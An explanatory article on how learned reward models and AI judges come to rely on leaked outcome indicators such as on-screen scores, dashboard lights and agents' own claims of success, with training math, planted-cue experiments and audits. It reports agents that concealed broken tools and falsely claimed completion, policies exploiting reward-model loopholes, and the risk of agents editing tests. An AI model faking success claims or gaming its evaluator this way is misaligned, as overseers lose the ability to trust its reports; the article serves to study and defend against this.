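# Auditing Learned Reward Models for Reliance on Leaked Outcome Indicators

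## What is a leaked outcome indicator, and when is relying on it a fault?

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour or text. People use its scores to train, select or grade an AI system. Reward models are useful when engineers can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A hand-written formula over the robot's sensors would capture the job only roughly, and a robot that maximised it might still do the job badly. Learning the reward model from human judgements removes the need for a formula, but it doesn't determine which parts of the input the model will use. If a game's screen displays the running score, a model that has to predict how well the game is going can use that number and ignore the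 rest of the screen.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of reward models for language models by stage. Developers use the scores to pick data for further training, to train the policy (the system that the scores shape), and to rank several finished outputs so that the user gets the best one. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) adds evaluation, where the score itself is the result.

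Reward models come in several forms. The classic one returns a single number and learns from comparisons. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, a person watches two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better. A neural network assigns a reward $\hat r$ to every step from the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$, and the sums over the clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ predict the person's choice:

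$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two sums, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Training adjusts the network so that the probabilities fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize predicted reward.

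Robotics also uses progress estimators, which estimate from video of a robot how far along the task is, for instance on a scale from 0 to 1. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) groups 114 methods into five families, one of which is progress estimators. Some progress estimators learn their scale from the order of frames in successful demonstrations, assuming that later frames show more progress.

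The newest form is the judge, a language or vision-language model prompted or trained to grade an answer or a trajectory (the record of one attempt at a task, including observations, actions and any written reasoning). *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a judge that supplies a reward for training a policy to predict what an environment will return to an agent. The judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the reward combines the mean score with the result of a rule-based checker in a ratio of nine to one. Before the judge sees the output, a parser removes everything except the predicted observation, so the policy cannot raise its score by praising its own work in its reasoning.

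### The brake light

That self-praise is an outcome indicator, a feature of the input that reports or accompanies the outcome without being the outcome. In the standard example, described in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), a system learns a reward function for driving by observing a human. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system learns to give positive reward to braking when the light is on, which is consistent with all the recorded drives. But the driver braked because of something on the road, not because of the light. A policy trained on this reward would probably be unsafe.

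*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the original version of this example, in which a network learns to copy a driver's actions and no reward model is involved. A network that sees the dashboard learns to brake only when the brake indicator is already on, but the same network trained with the dashboard masked drives well. De Haan et al. also tested the idea in Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. In Pong, policies that could see the number fitted held-out expert play better than policies that couldn't, but scored worse when they played the game.

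An indicator is leaked when it is in the reward model's input even though the developers meant the model to judge the outcome without it. Researchers in medical machine learning often use the word more narrowly. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) define an information leak as information that is unintentionally present in the training data and will be absent when the model is applied. That definition would miss the self-praise, which is present in both training and use.

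A leaked outcome indicator is not always a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts by test results. A rule built on a shortcut passes tests drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere, where the intended solution would still work. Grass, for example, is a shortcut for recognising cows but not an outcome indicator. A score display is an outcome indicator, and it isn't a shortcut as long as it stays on the screen and stays correct.

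### Where indicators come from

Some indicators are readouts, which a device or program computes from the outcome itself. Game scores are a clear example. Michaud and colleagues found that a reward model for the Atari game Seaquest was most sensitive to the score display. Christiano and colleagues had anticipated this problem three years earlier and blacked out the score area in all seven of their Atari games. They also covered the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

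Other indicators merely accompany the outcome. Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, so the length of the recording reveals how the attempt went. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes for this reason. Elapsed time is a subtler indicator because it doesn't depend on a special event like a fall. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) found that, in demonstrations of two repetitive tasks, time alone correctly predicted the number of repetitions a robot had completed at 89% of steps on one task and 80% on the other. The study concerns policies that imitate demonstrations, but a progress estimator that learns from similar recordings encounters the same pattern. For software agents, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that language-model judges took long, complex sequences of program calls as evidence of a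 finished task, whether or not any call had changed anything.

A third source of leaked indicators is someone's reaction to the outcome. Clinicians typically prescribe antibiotics after they diagnose sepsis, so a sepsis predictor that uses prescriptions as an input is indirectly given the diagnosis. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, lists this as an error. A chest drain on an X-ray is also a reaction, since it shows that a doctor has already treated the patient.

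An agent's claims about its own work can also be indicators. When an agent ends its work with "the fix works", that claim becomes part of the trajectory, and it may be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents faced broken tools or missing files, concealed the problem and reported success. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now track false claims of completion in the documents they publish with new models.

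### What causes what

These origins matter because they determine what else can change the indicator. In the basic case, the outcome causes both the label and the indicator. When the task succeeds, a person or program sees this and records a success, and the score goes up or the light comes on. The label and indicator therefore agree in the training data, although neither influences the other. A model that learns to predict the label does well by using the indicator, and its error on held-out data from the same source will not show whether it has learned the outcome or the indicator.

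The policy adds up to two more arrows. One runs from the policy to the outcome, and training should strengthen it. For some indicators, another runs from the policy straight to the indicator. For example, any agent that can write text can claim success without achieving it, whereas a game-playing policy can usually raise the displayed score only by scoring.

Elapsed time fits the picture less neatly, because progress does not cause time to pass. The two rise together because demonstrators work at a steady pace, so the association comes from how people collected the data. In the diagram of reward learning in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), a feature with no bearing on the reward can correlate with one that matters either because they share a cause or because data collection was biased. *Counterfactual Invariance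 to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that the direction of causation also affects the remedy, because a training method that makes a model ignore an irrelevant feature has to differ according to whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

### Three conditions for a fault

Relying on a leaked indicator is harmless as long as the indicator stays available and keeps tracking the outcome. Reliance becomes a fault if the indicator is unavailable when the reward model is used, if its relationship to the outcome changes, or if the policy can change the indicator without changing the outcome.

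Hospital data provide a clear example of an indicator that is unavailable when the model is used. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital from billing codes alone, using records of 180,640 patients. Their best model reached an AUROC of 0.976, meaning it ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 98 times in 100. Its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, so a doctor could not have had the prediction in time to use it. Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used such codes. A reward model trained on game footage with the score visible has the same problem when someone runs it on footage without the score.

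The link between an indicator and the outcome can also change while the indicator stays visible. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals, for example from a metal token that one of them placed on its scans, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. A progress estimator that relies on elapsed time has a similar problem the first time a robot fails. Demonstrations contain almost no idle stretches, so training rarely penalises this reliance, but when a real robot drops the cup and stands still, time passes without progress. The usual check, which tests whether later frames of a successful run get higher values, does not catch this. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for such models, points out that a model whose predictions simply rise with time can score well on that test.

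Reward models differ from medical predictors on the last condition. Patients do not take antibiotics to raise their sepsis score, but training changes a policy in whatever direction raises its reward. If writing a claim of success raises the reward, training will favour the claim. Tien and colleagues measured how far this kind of drift can go, using joint angles and velocities instead of an outcome indicator. Their reward model for a simulated reaching arm picked the better of two held-out trajectories 96.6% of the time. The policy trained on it folded its arm and spun, and it succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward.

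Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a system optimises against a reward model, the more accurate the model needs to be. A weakness that a policy would learn to exploit after a million training steps can be tolerable in a model that only filters finished recordings. Selection still applies some optimisation pressure, though. If a developer keeps the best-scored of 26 attempts, that attempt may be the one with the most confident remarks.

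### The case for reading the indicator

A serious objection is that the reward model often cannot observe the outcome, and indicators are all it has. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that a software agent's success may depend on files, database records or the result of running a program, which need not appear in the text the judge receives. A test report produced by the environment is then the best evidence available, and a judge that ignored it would be less accurate. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) gives an idea of how often judges err without such evidence. Its two language-model judges assessed repairs to security flaws without running them, and they agreed with actual execution in only 76% to 81% of cases.

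Lasko and colleagues extend the argument to all process information. A radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why, and a pathologist asks about the clinical situation behind the biopsy. They see no reason why a model should not use such information if it can infer it from its input.

The objection is right about the environment's report, and the three conditions explain why. The report is available when the judge needs it, it follows from what the code does, and an agent without write access to the tests can change it only by changing the code. If the agent can edit the tests, the same report becomes a risk. Whether relying on an indicator is a fault therefore depends on both the indicator and how it is used, so a list of forbidden features isn't enough to identify the fault.

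The risk for a developer is a model that ranks weak evidence above strong evidence. In a transcript from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge had to decide whether an agent had migrated a customer database. The judge queried the database, counted the inserted rows, checked the identifiers and required blanks, and found everything in order. But its prompt also included a statement that an expert had found the migration a failure. The judge answered "no" with a confidence of 0.7, citing deference to the expert. Better evidence does not automatically fix this problem. When *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave a judge the complete server logs in addition to the transcript, the judge missed the same 12 of 27 safety violations as it had without the logs.

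Execution is also an imperfect standard. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that most problems in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks, come with only three to five checks, so wrong code can pass. *R2E-Gym* (2025) compared two ways of choosing among 26 attempts at a software repair. Tests alone picked a correct repair for 43.7% of problems, a learned scorer that read the trajectory without running any code did so for 42.8%, and the two combined reached 51%. The tests could not separate many of the candidates, and a few tests passed wrong repairs and failed correct ones. The learned scorer gave much of its attention to the agent's own positive remarks, which could mislead it. But its result fell to 37.6% when it saw only the finished repair, so the trajectory helped on average.

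### Reliance as a quantity

Whether a model uses an indicator and whether it should are separate questions, and the first has a numerical answer. Reliance is how much the model's output changes when the indicator changes and the outcome does not:

$$\text{reliance} = r(x \text{ with indicator on}) - r(x \text{ with indicator off}), \quad \text{outcome fixed}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model and $x$ is one input, such as a trajectory. In the brake light example, $x$ is a moment of driving, and its two versions differ only in the light. Reber and colleagues average the same difference over many texts to measure a reward model's sensitivity to any attribute of a response.

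The clause about the outcome is needed because a reward model's average score can differ between inputs with and without the indicator even when the model doesn't rely on it. Suppose that 90% of attempts ending in "task complete" succeeded, and 20% of the others did. A perfect reward model that ignores the message and gives 1 to every success and 0 to every failure would average 0.9 on the first group and 0.2 on the second. The difference between the averages is 0.7, although the model's true reliance on the message is zero.

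Reward scores have no natural unit, so measured reliance has to be compared with something to be interpreted. For a model trained on comparisons, the formula above converts it into a change in predicted preference. If an indicator adds 2 to the total for one of two otherwise equal clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers that clip rises from 50% to 88%. A more practical comparison is with the difference between the model's scores for a success and a failure when the indicator is the same in both. If reliance exceeds that difference, a failed attempt with the indicator outranks a successful one without it.

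The answer also depends on which inputs go into the average. Reber and colleagues found that the effect of an attribute on texts that already have it can differ substantially from its effect on texts that lack it. For a judge that accepts or rejects finished work, failed attempts matter most, because reliance there raises the false-pass rate, the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) measured this effect with three language-model judges, which assessed code repairs from 21 agent configurations with or without the agent's closing message. On repairs that failed the tests, the message changed the acceptance rate by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol, and all three confidence intervals included zero. These judges showed no measurable reliance on the agent's claim of success in this task, even though such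 a claim is about as easy for a policy to produce as any indicator could be.

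## How does training make a reward model depend on an indicator?

During training, any feature that helps a reward model predict the recorded choices gains weight. An indicator gains more weight when it agrees with those choices more often and when the model's other cues explain them less well. Both effects are easy to calculate from the standard training formula.

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns paired comparisons into scores. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players. The probability that Christiano and colleagues computed for two clips is the same model written out in full. Let $\Delta$ be the total predicted reward of the preferred clip minus that of the rejected clip. The model's probability for the recorded choice, and the loss for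 that pair, are then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln P = \ln\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

Training minimises the average loss over all recorded pairs. A pair has a loss of 0.69 when $\Delta = 0$, 0.13 when $\Delta = 2$, and 0.02 when $\Delta = 4$. A larger gap in the right direction always lowers the loss a little, but never to zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores each clip as $r = w_I I + w_Q Q$, where $I$ is an indicator, such as a "task complete" message, and $Q$ is a cue about the quality of the work, such as how clean the table looks. The two clips in a pair always differ by 1 in each feature. The labeller always prefers the clip with the message, because the message has always been true so far, and prefers the clip that looks cleaner 90% of the time.

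The gap $\Delta$ is therefore $w_I + w_Q$ in 90% of pairs and $w_I - w_Q$ in the other 10%, and the average loss is

$$L = 0.9\,\ln\left(1+e^{-(w_I+w_Q)}\right) + 0.1\,\ln\left(1+e^{-(w_I-w_Q)}\right)$$

Raising $w_I$ lowers both terms whatever its current value, so no finite weight is best and the indicator's weight grows without limit. Raising $w_Q$ lowers the first term but raises the second. The two effects balance when

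$$\frac{0.9}{1+e^{w_I+w_Q}} = \frac{0.1}{1+e^{w_I-w_Q}}$$

Once $w_I$ is large, the 1s in the denominators hardly matter and $e^{w_I}$ cancels, leaving $e^{2w_Q} = 9$. The quality weight therefore settles near $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Without the indicator ($w_I = 0$) it would have been $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, so the indicator has halved the weight on quality.

Real training limits how large weights grow. Ibarz and colleagues, for instance, penalised large weights and large predicted rewards to prevent overfitting. A penalty on the squared weights would also stop the growth in this example, but the indicator would still have the larger weight, however strong the penalty.

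Now suppose the message is right in only 98% of pairs, and its errors are independent of the quality cue's errors. The best weight for each cue is then the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is $\ln(0.98/0.02) = \ln 49 \approx 3.89$ for the message and $\ln(0.90/0.10) = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$ for quality. When the cues conflict, the model scores the clip showing poor work with the message $3.89 - 2.20 = 1.69$ higher than the clip showing good work without it, and gives the clip with the message a 0.84 probability of being preferred.

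This inference is correct on the training data. The cues conflict in 11.6% of pairs, and the message is right in 84% of those. Held-out pairs from the same source have the same proportions, so the model picks the preferred clip in 98% of them, while a model that ignored the message would do so in only 90%. A developer who compares the two models on held-out accuracy will therefore choose the one that relies on the indicator. If the message later starts to appear at random, that model's accuracy falls to 50%, because it follows the message whenever the cues conflict. The quality cue would still be right 90% of the time.

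Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse many features at once in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. Using an approximation that holds when score differences are small, they prove that a feature with no bearing on quality generally gains weight if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with a feature that does matter. Even unlimited data from the same source doesn't remove this weight.

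The exception is when quality alone sets the odds in the Bradley-Terry formula and the model can see everything that bears on quality. The two effects then cancel, and the irrelevant feature ends up with no weight. This is a standard property of logistic regression, which gives no weight to a feature that adds no information to the others. In the worked example, the message gains weight because the quality cue is wrong on a tenth of the pairs and the message compensates for those errors. A reward model that is bad at judging the work therefore leaves more of the preferences for an indicator to explain.

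### Three routes to agreement

The example assumes that the indicator and label agree. In practice, this agreement can arise in three ways, and preventing one does not prevent the others.

In the simplest case, a reward model learns to depend on an indicator because the indicator is in its input and is accurate. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues had a program label the clips by the true game reward. The reward model could have read almost exactly what decided the label from the on-screen score, so they blacked out the score, as Christiano and colleagues had done. This keeps the information from the model, provided that nothing else on the screen reveals it.

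A reward model can also come to depend on an indicator because the labeller sees it and labels by it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested GPT-4 as a labeller on pairs of answers that differed only in one feature of format or tone. With ties counted as half, GPT-4 preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with an affirmative tone 88.75% of the time. The evidence on people is weaker because there was no matching test of human labellers with edited answers. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot site, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the rejected ones, but better answers may simply use more bold text.

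Hiding the indicator from the reward model doesn't correct these labels. If a labeller passes a broken repair because the agent claimed it works, the label stays wrong even if the claim is deleted, and training will favour whatever else tends to accompany such claims. Held-out labels from the same labeller contain the same mistakes. Preventing these mistakes requires hiding the indicator from the labeller or having the labeller check the work.

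The third route is sampling, which can create dependence even when every label is correct. To get more training data, Ibarz and colleagues paired clips from the policy's early play with clips from expert demonstrations and automatically labelled the demonstration as better, without anyone comparing them. Any feature that distinguishes expert clips from early policy clips therefore predicts the label. The extra labels helped in three games that are hard to explore, but hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrator had missed the best strategy.

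The distinguishing feature can be tiny. Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that if the black patch covering the score was in a slightly different position in the demonstrations than in the policy's own play, scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. They attribute this to the algorithm that trained the policy. But a reward model trained on demonstration-versus-play pairs could use the misplaced patch just as easily, even though the patch was added to remove an indicator. Progress estimators trained only on successful demonstrations can similarly come to depend on elapsed time.

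Sampling can mislead text models too. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that learned to pick the odd one out from five foods. In each training set, four items came from one category, such as fruit, and one came from elsewhere. When the main category is fruit, picking the item that is not a fruit is always correct. When the main category changed, the model often did no better than chance (20%).

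### Planting a cue and measuring uptake

Several teams have planted an indicator in preference data to separate its effect from that of the quality that usually accompanies it, and measured how strongly the model relies on it.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn to depend on a format from very little data. They removed every example containing the format from a public set of comparisons and trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on the rest. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. On 200 test pairs that differed only in the list, the model preferred the list 51% of the time without the added pairs, 71.5% when they made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. Bold text needed more examples. The model preferred it 57.5% of the time without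 added pairs, 61% at 0.14%, and 88% at 0.7%. With 200 test pairs, the rise to 61% could be noise.

The Bradley-Terry formula makes these figures less surprising. A pair in which neither answer has a list gives no direct evidence about how much weight lists should get. In the pairs where only one answer had a list, that answer won every time and nothing else differed. The learned weight depends on how consistently the indicator agrees with the label in the pairs where the indicator differs, and much less on its share of the whole dataset. The bias also carried over to policies. Those trained on continuing feedback from the reward model used more bold text and lists than a policy trained on a single batch of its judgments.

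In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) planted a cue that matched the label perfectly. In their simulated robot tasks, the arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, which always had the same colour within each task. They trained a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each task, then swapped the colours. The figures give the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the better trajectory higher.

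| Task | State data, original colours | State data, swapped colours | Images, original colours | Images, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98 | 54 | 83 | 17 |
| Push | 100 | 99 | 100 | 61 |
| Place | 100 | 83 | 98 | 46 |
| Pull | 100 | 87 | 100 | 5 |

The accuracies on the original colours are almost no help in predicting what follows. When two cues are both always right, the formula doesn't determine which one gets the weight, so the outcome depends on which one the network learns more easily. That is probably why the same tasks gave such different results. Models given the simulator's state data mostly kept working, while in images colour is likely to be easier to learn than size.

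In a second test, the team used something closer to an outcome indicator than the colour in the first test. They recorded the better attempts at a pushing task against a blue background and the worse ones against grey, and did the reverse for a similar task with a wall. When they swapped the backgrounds, accuracy was 23% on the first task and 11% on the second. Like the dashboard light, the background had always accompanied the outcome without affecting it.

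Imperfect cues produce milder failures. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the better choice, but irrelevant features such as building age and lobby size were almost perfectly correlated with it. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to a score computed from how much training has changed the probability of each response. The model chose correctly in 92% of cases like those in training, 74% when the irrelevant features no longer predicted the better choice, and 64% when their correlation with it was reversed. So the model had learned a good deal about the relevant features as well as the irrelevant ones.

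An experiment on an agent, with no learned preference model, suggests that a model's reliance on an indicator also depends on what else it is learning. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on factual questions, for which web search is useful, and maths problems, for which running code is useful. In one run they put a meaningless web-index tag on every factual question. The agent then searched the web on 40% of grade-school maths problems with the tag and on 1% of the same problems without it. In other runs, putting tags that suggested programming on the maths problems had little effect. The agent had improved at factual questions during training but barely at maths, so it came to rely on the tag only where it was learning a behaviour that earned reward.

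### Reward confusion in a fixed dataset

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) study cases where the true reward depends on one feature but the model learns to use another that is correlated with it. Tien and colleagues had examined this problem two years earlier. In offline preference learning, the reward model learns from a fixed collection of trajectories before any policy trains on it. If the policy later finds a way to get the indicator without the outcome, no one labels that behaviour and corrects the model. Ibarz and colleagues had earlier found that, in three of their nine games, policies trained on a frozen reward model exploited loopholes and scored far worse than policies trained while new comparisons kept coming in.

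Three of the six test tasks that Chen and colleagues built contain a clear outcome indicator. An agent crosses a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and goes still when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, still water indicates success, but an agent can make the water still by stopping anywhere.

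Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose comparisons more carefully, using a method called IMPEC that keeps a ranked list of trajectories. At each step, it picks the trajectory whose position in the ranking would be most informative about the reward model's uncertain weights. It collects comparisons until it can place that trajectory, then infers preferences between it and every other trajectory on the list. With the same number of comparisons, policies trained on the resulting reward did better on average than those from standard training in all six tasks, though the difference was slight in two of them. In a task with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7. Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong" because they had only five training runs per method.

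The variation between those runs may be the more useful result. In the lava task, the standard deviation across runs with standard training was 12.8, larger than the mean, because some runs learned to reward the goal and others the wrong feature. An audit of one reward model is therefore weak evidence about another trained the same way.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes reward confusion to limited preference data, but collecting more of it seems to do little. In a blog post on their hotel paper, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, Moya's team report that a neural network's accuracy with the planted correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Hwang and colleagues likewise found only marginal gains for standard training between 200 and 2,000 comparisons per task. The datasets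 had too few pairs in which the cues disagree, and more samples from the same source didn't supply them.

The team's own remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant features, and picks the "winner" of each at random. If the model's score gap on such a pair is $m$, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+e^{m}\right)$$

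which is lowest at $m = 0$. Since quality is equal, only the irrelevant features can create a gap, and training shrinks their weights. In the first worked example, suppose that one pair in ten is a tie in which only one clip has the message. The indicator's weight then settles at about 2.4 instead of growing without limit, and the quality weight at about 1.2. If half the pairs are ties, the weights are about 0.6 and 1.8, and quality wins. In the hotel experiment, ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87%, with no loss on ordinary cases.

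Some ties are much more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) choose the ties on which an already trained model shows the largest score gap, because these are the pairs on which it relies most on the indicator. In a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, they inserted more emojis into the safer of two answers during training and fewer at test time. Accuracy was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

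Tie training mainly addresses the sampling route. It requires someone to know that two responses are equally good, and a labeller already misled by the indicator can't reliably judge that. The blog post acknowledges this. If careful inspection is the best judgement available, training on ties can reduce the weight the model gives to what looks good at a glance, but it can't teach the model to detect more than careful inspection can.

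Other remedies use more information or change the model. Hwang and colleagues attached a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the model to explain the choice using the part of its representation that matched the reason. With images and all four tasks, accuracy under swapped colours was 96% to 100%, compared with 53% to 87% for the same model without reasons. The reasons came from the simulation and were always correct, whereas human explanations would sometimes be wrong.

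*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the model's internal representation into factors that should affect the reward and factors, such as length and style, that should not. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) offers a mathematical justification for a related method, with features coded as plus or minus 1, much as in the worked example. The justification assumes that no irrelevant feature is an effect of a relevant one. This assumption may be reasonable for answer length, but it excludes a score display, which rises because the player has done well.

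## What did the first reward-model audits find, in the model and in the policy trained on it?

In the planting experiments, researchers already knew which cue to test. Michaud and colleagues wanted to find out what a finished reward model relied on without knowing the cue in advance. To their knowledge, nobody had applied neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions before. Researchers usually checked a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaved, but a policy could do badly either because the reward model was wrong or because the reinforcement-learning algorithm had failed to maximise a good one.

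The reward models in the first audits had an easy task. Each was trained to predict the true reward at every step of an expert policy's play, rather than to learn from human comparisons. Bad labels therefore can't explain anything odd in what the models learned.

The audit began with gradient maps and occlusion maps of the input. A gradient map shows, for each pixel, how much the predicted reward would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. An occlusion map shows how much the prediction changes when each patch of the screen is blurred in turn. The team used these maps to guess what a model was doing, then tested the guess with handmade inputs, some of which would never occur in normal play.

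### A reward for missing goals

The simplest environment was a grid of 11 by 11 grey pixels in which an agent moves to a goal block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the goal, and 0 otherwise. The reward model received the frames before and after each move. The environment's code finds the goal in the earlier frame and checks whether the agent covers that spot in the later one. But the model's gradients were far larger in the later frame, so it made little use of the earlier frame, which shows where the goal had been.

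Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned a different rule, which outputs 0 if a goal is visible in the later frame and 1 if not. This rule is always right in ordinary play, because the goal disappears only when the agent stands on it. They told the two rules apart using three hand-made inputs.

| Hand-made input | Correct reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
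| Two goals, one of which the agent has just reached | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Negative |

The last row also shows that the guess was slightly off. The model was penalising visible goals, and a screen full of them pushed its output below zero. A missing goal is an outcome indicator, and this model relied on it almost completely.

### Seaquest and Breakout

The two Atari models each saw the last four frames of a game and predicted whether the player had just scored. Both games, Seaquest and Breakout, display a running score. Occlusion maps showed that the Seaquest model was most sensitive to that display, while the Breakout model was most sensitive to the ball.

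The difference comes from a delay of one time step. Seaquest updates its display in the same step as the reward, so the score area changes exactly when the model should output 1. The model only has to detect that some pixels have changed, without reading the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later, so the old score is still on the screen when the reward arrives. The model therefore has to use the ball, which is close to the blocks and moving towards them just before a point.

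Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen and ran the same trained models. The Breakout model's predictions stayed the same and still rose at the right moments, while the Seaquest model's became very noisy. The team recommended removing the display before testing any reward-learning method on Atari, as Christiano's and Ibarz's teams had already done.

### What happened to the policies

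A noisy reward can still be useful, so the team also trained new policies for 10 million steps on each kind of reward, with the score shown or removed. All the learned rewards came from models trained with the score visible. The returns below are true game scores, and the last column divides the learned-reward result by the true-reward result in the same row.

| Game | Score on screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
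|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | No | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the score in Seaquest cut the return with the learned reward from 712 to 540. The return with the true reward also fell, from 1746 to 934, although the true reward doesn't depend on the display, so the first drop may not come from the reward model's reliance on the score. The policies themselves may have used the score, or results may have varied a lot between runs. The table gives one figure per condition and no spread. As a share of the true-reward return, the learned-reward return rose from 41% to 58% when the score was removed.

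These numbers therefore show no sign that relying on the score harmed the policy, but they are weak evidence either way. Isolating the effect would require a second Seaquest reward model trained with the score hidden. Even with the score on screen, policies trained on the learned rewards lost about 60% of the return in both games, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

The gridworld result is clearer. Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners at once and used the reward model that penalised visible goals. Its outputs were now wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Policies trained on it still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal hid one of the two goal blocks and so earned more than anything else.

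The same model would fail in an environment that Michaud and colleagues suggest but didn't build, where touching an added object removes all the goals. The model would reward the agent for going to that object, and the agent would earn nothing under the true reward. In Seaquest, the policy has no comparable way to exploit its reward model, short of a bug in the game.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

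Some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, never affect the best policy. In the gridworld with two goals, the model's output was roughly 0 where the true reward was 1, and a small negative number where the true reward was 0. This is equivalent to scaling down the true reward and subtracting a constant.

A less obvious case is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and let $\gamma$, the discount factor, be a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two rewards as equivalent if, for some positive $\lambda$,

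$$R_2(u,a,v) = \lambda R_1(u,a,v) + \gamma\Phi(v) - \Phi(u)$$

where $u$ is the state before the action $a$ and $v$ is the state after it. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added terms cancel except for the first and last, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(\text{last state}) - \Phi(\text{first state})$. In a long episode the part with $\gamma^T$ shrinks to nothing, and the policy can't choose its starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Any other kind of added term changes the best policy for some reward and some environment.

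Suppose $\Phi$ is the reading on a progress bar. A reward model that adds reward when the bar rises and takes it back when the bar falls relies heavily on the bar, but the best policy under it is still the right one. This is not guaranteed if the model rewards a high reading at every step, because a policy could gain reward by keeping the bar high. The guarantee also fails in short episodes, because a policy can finish with the bar high and keep the reward. A judge that gives one score to a finished trajectory has a similar problem, since no later step cancels the reward it gave for the indicator.

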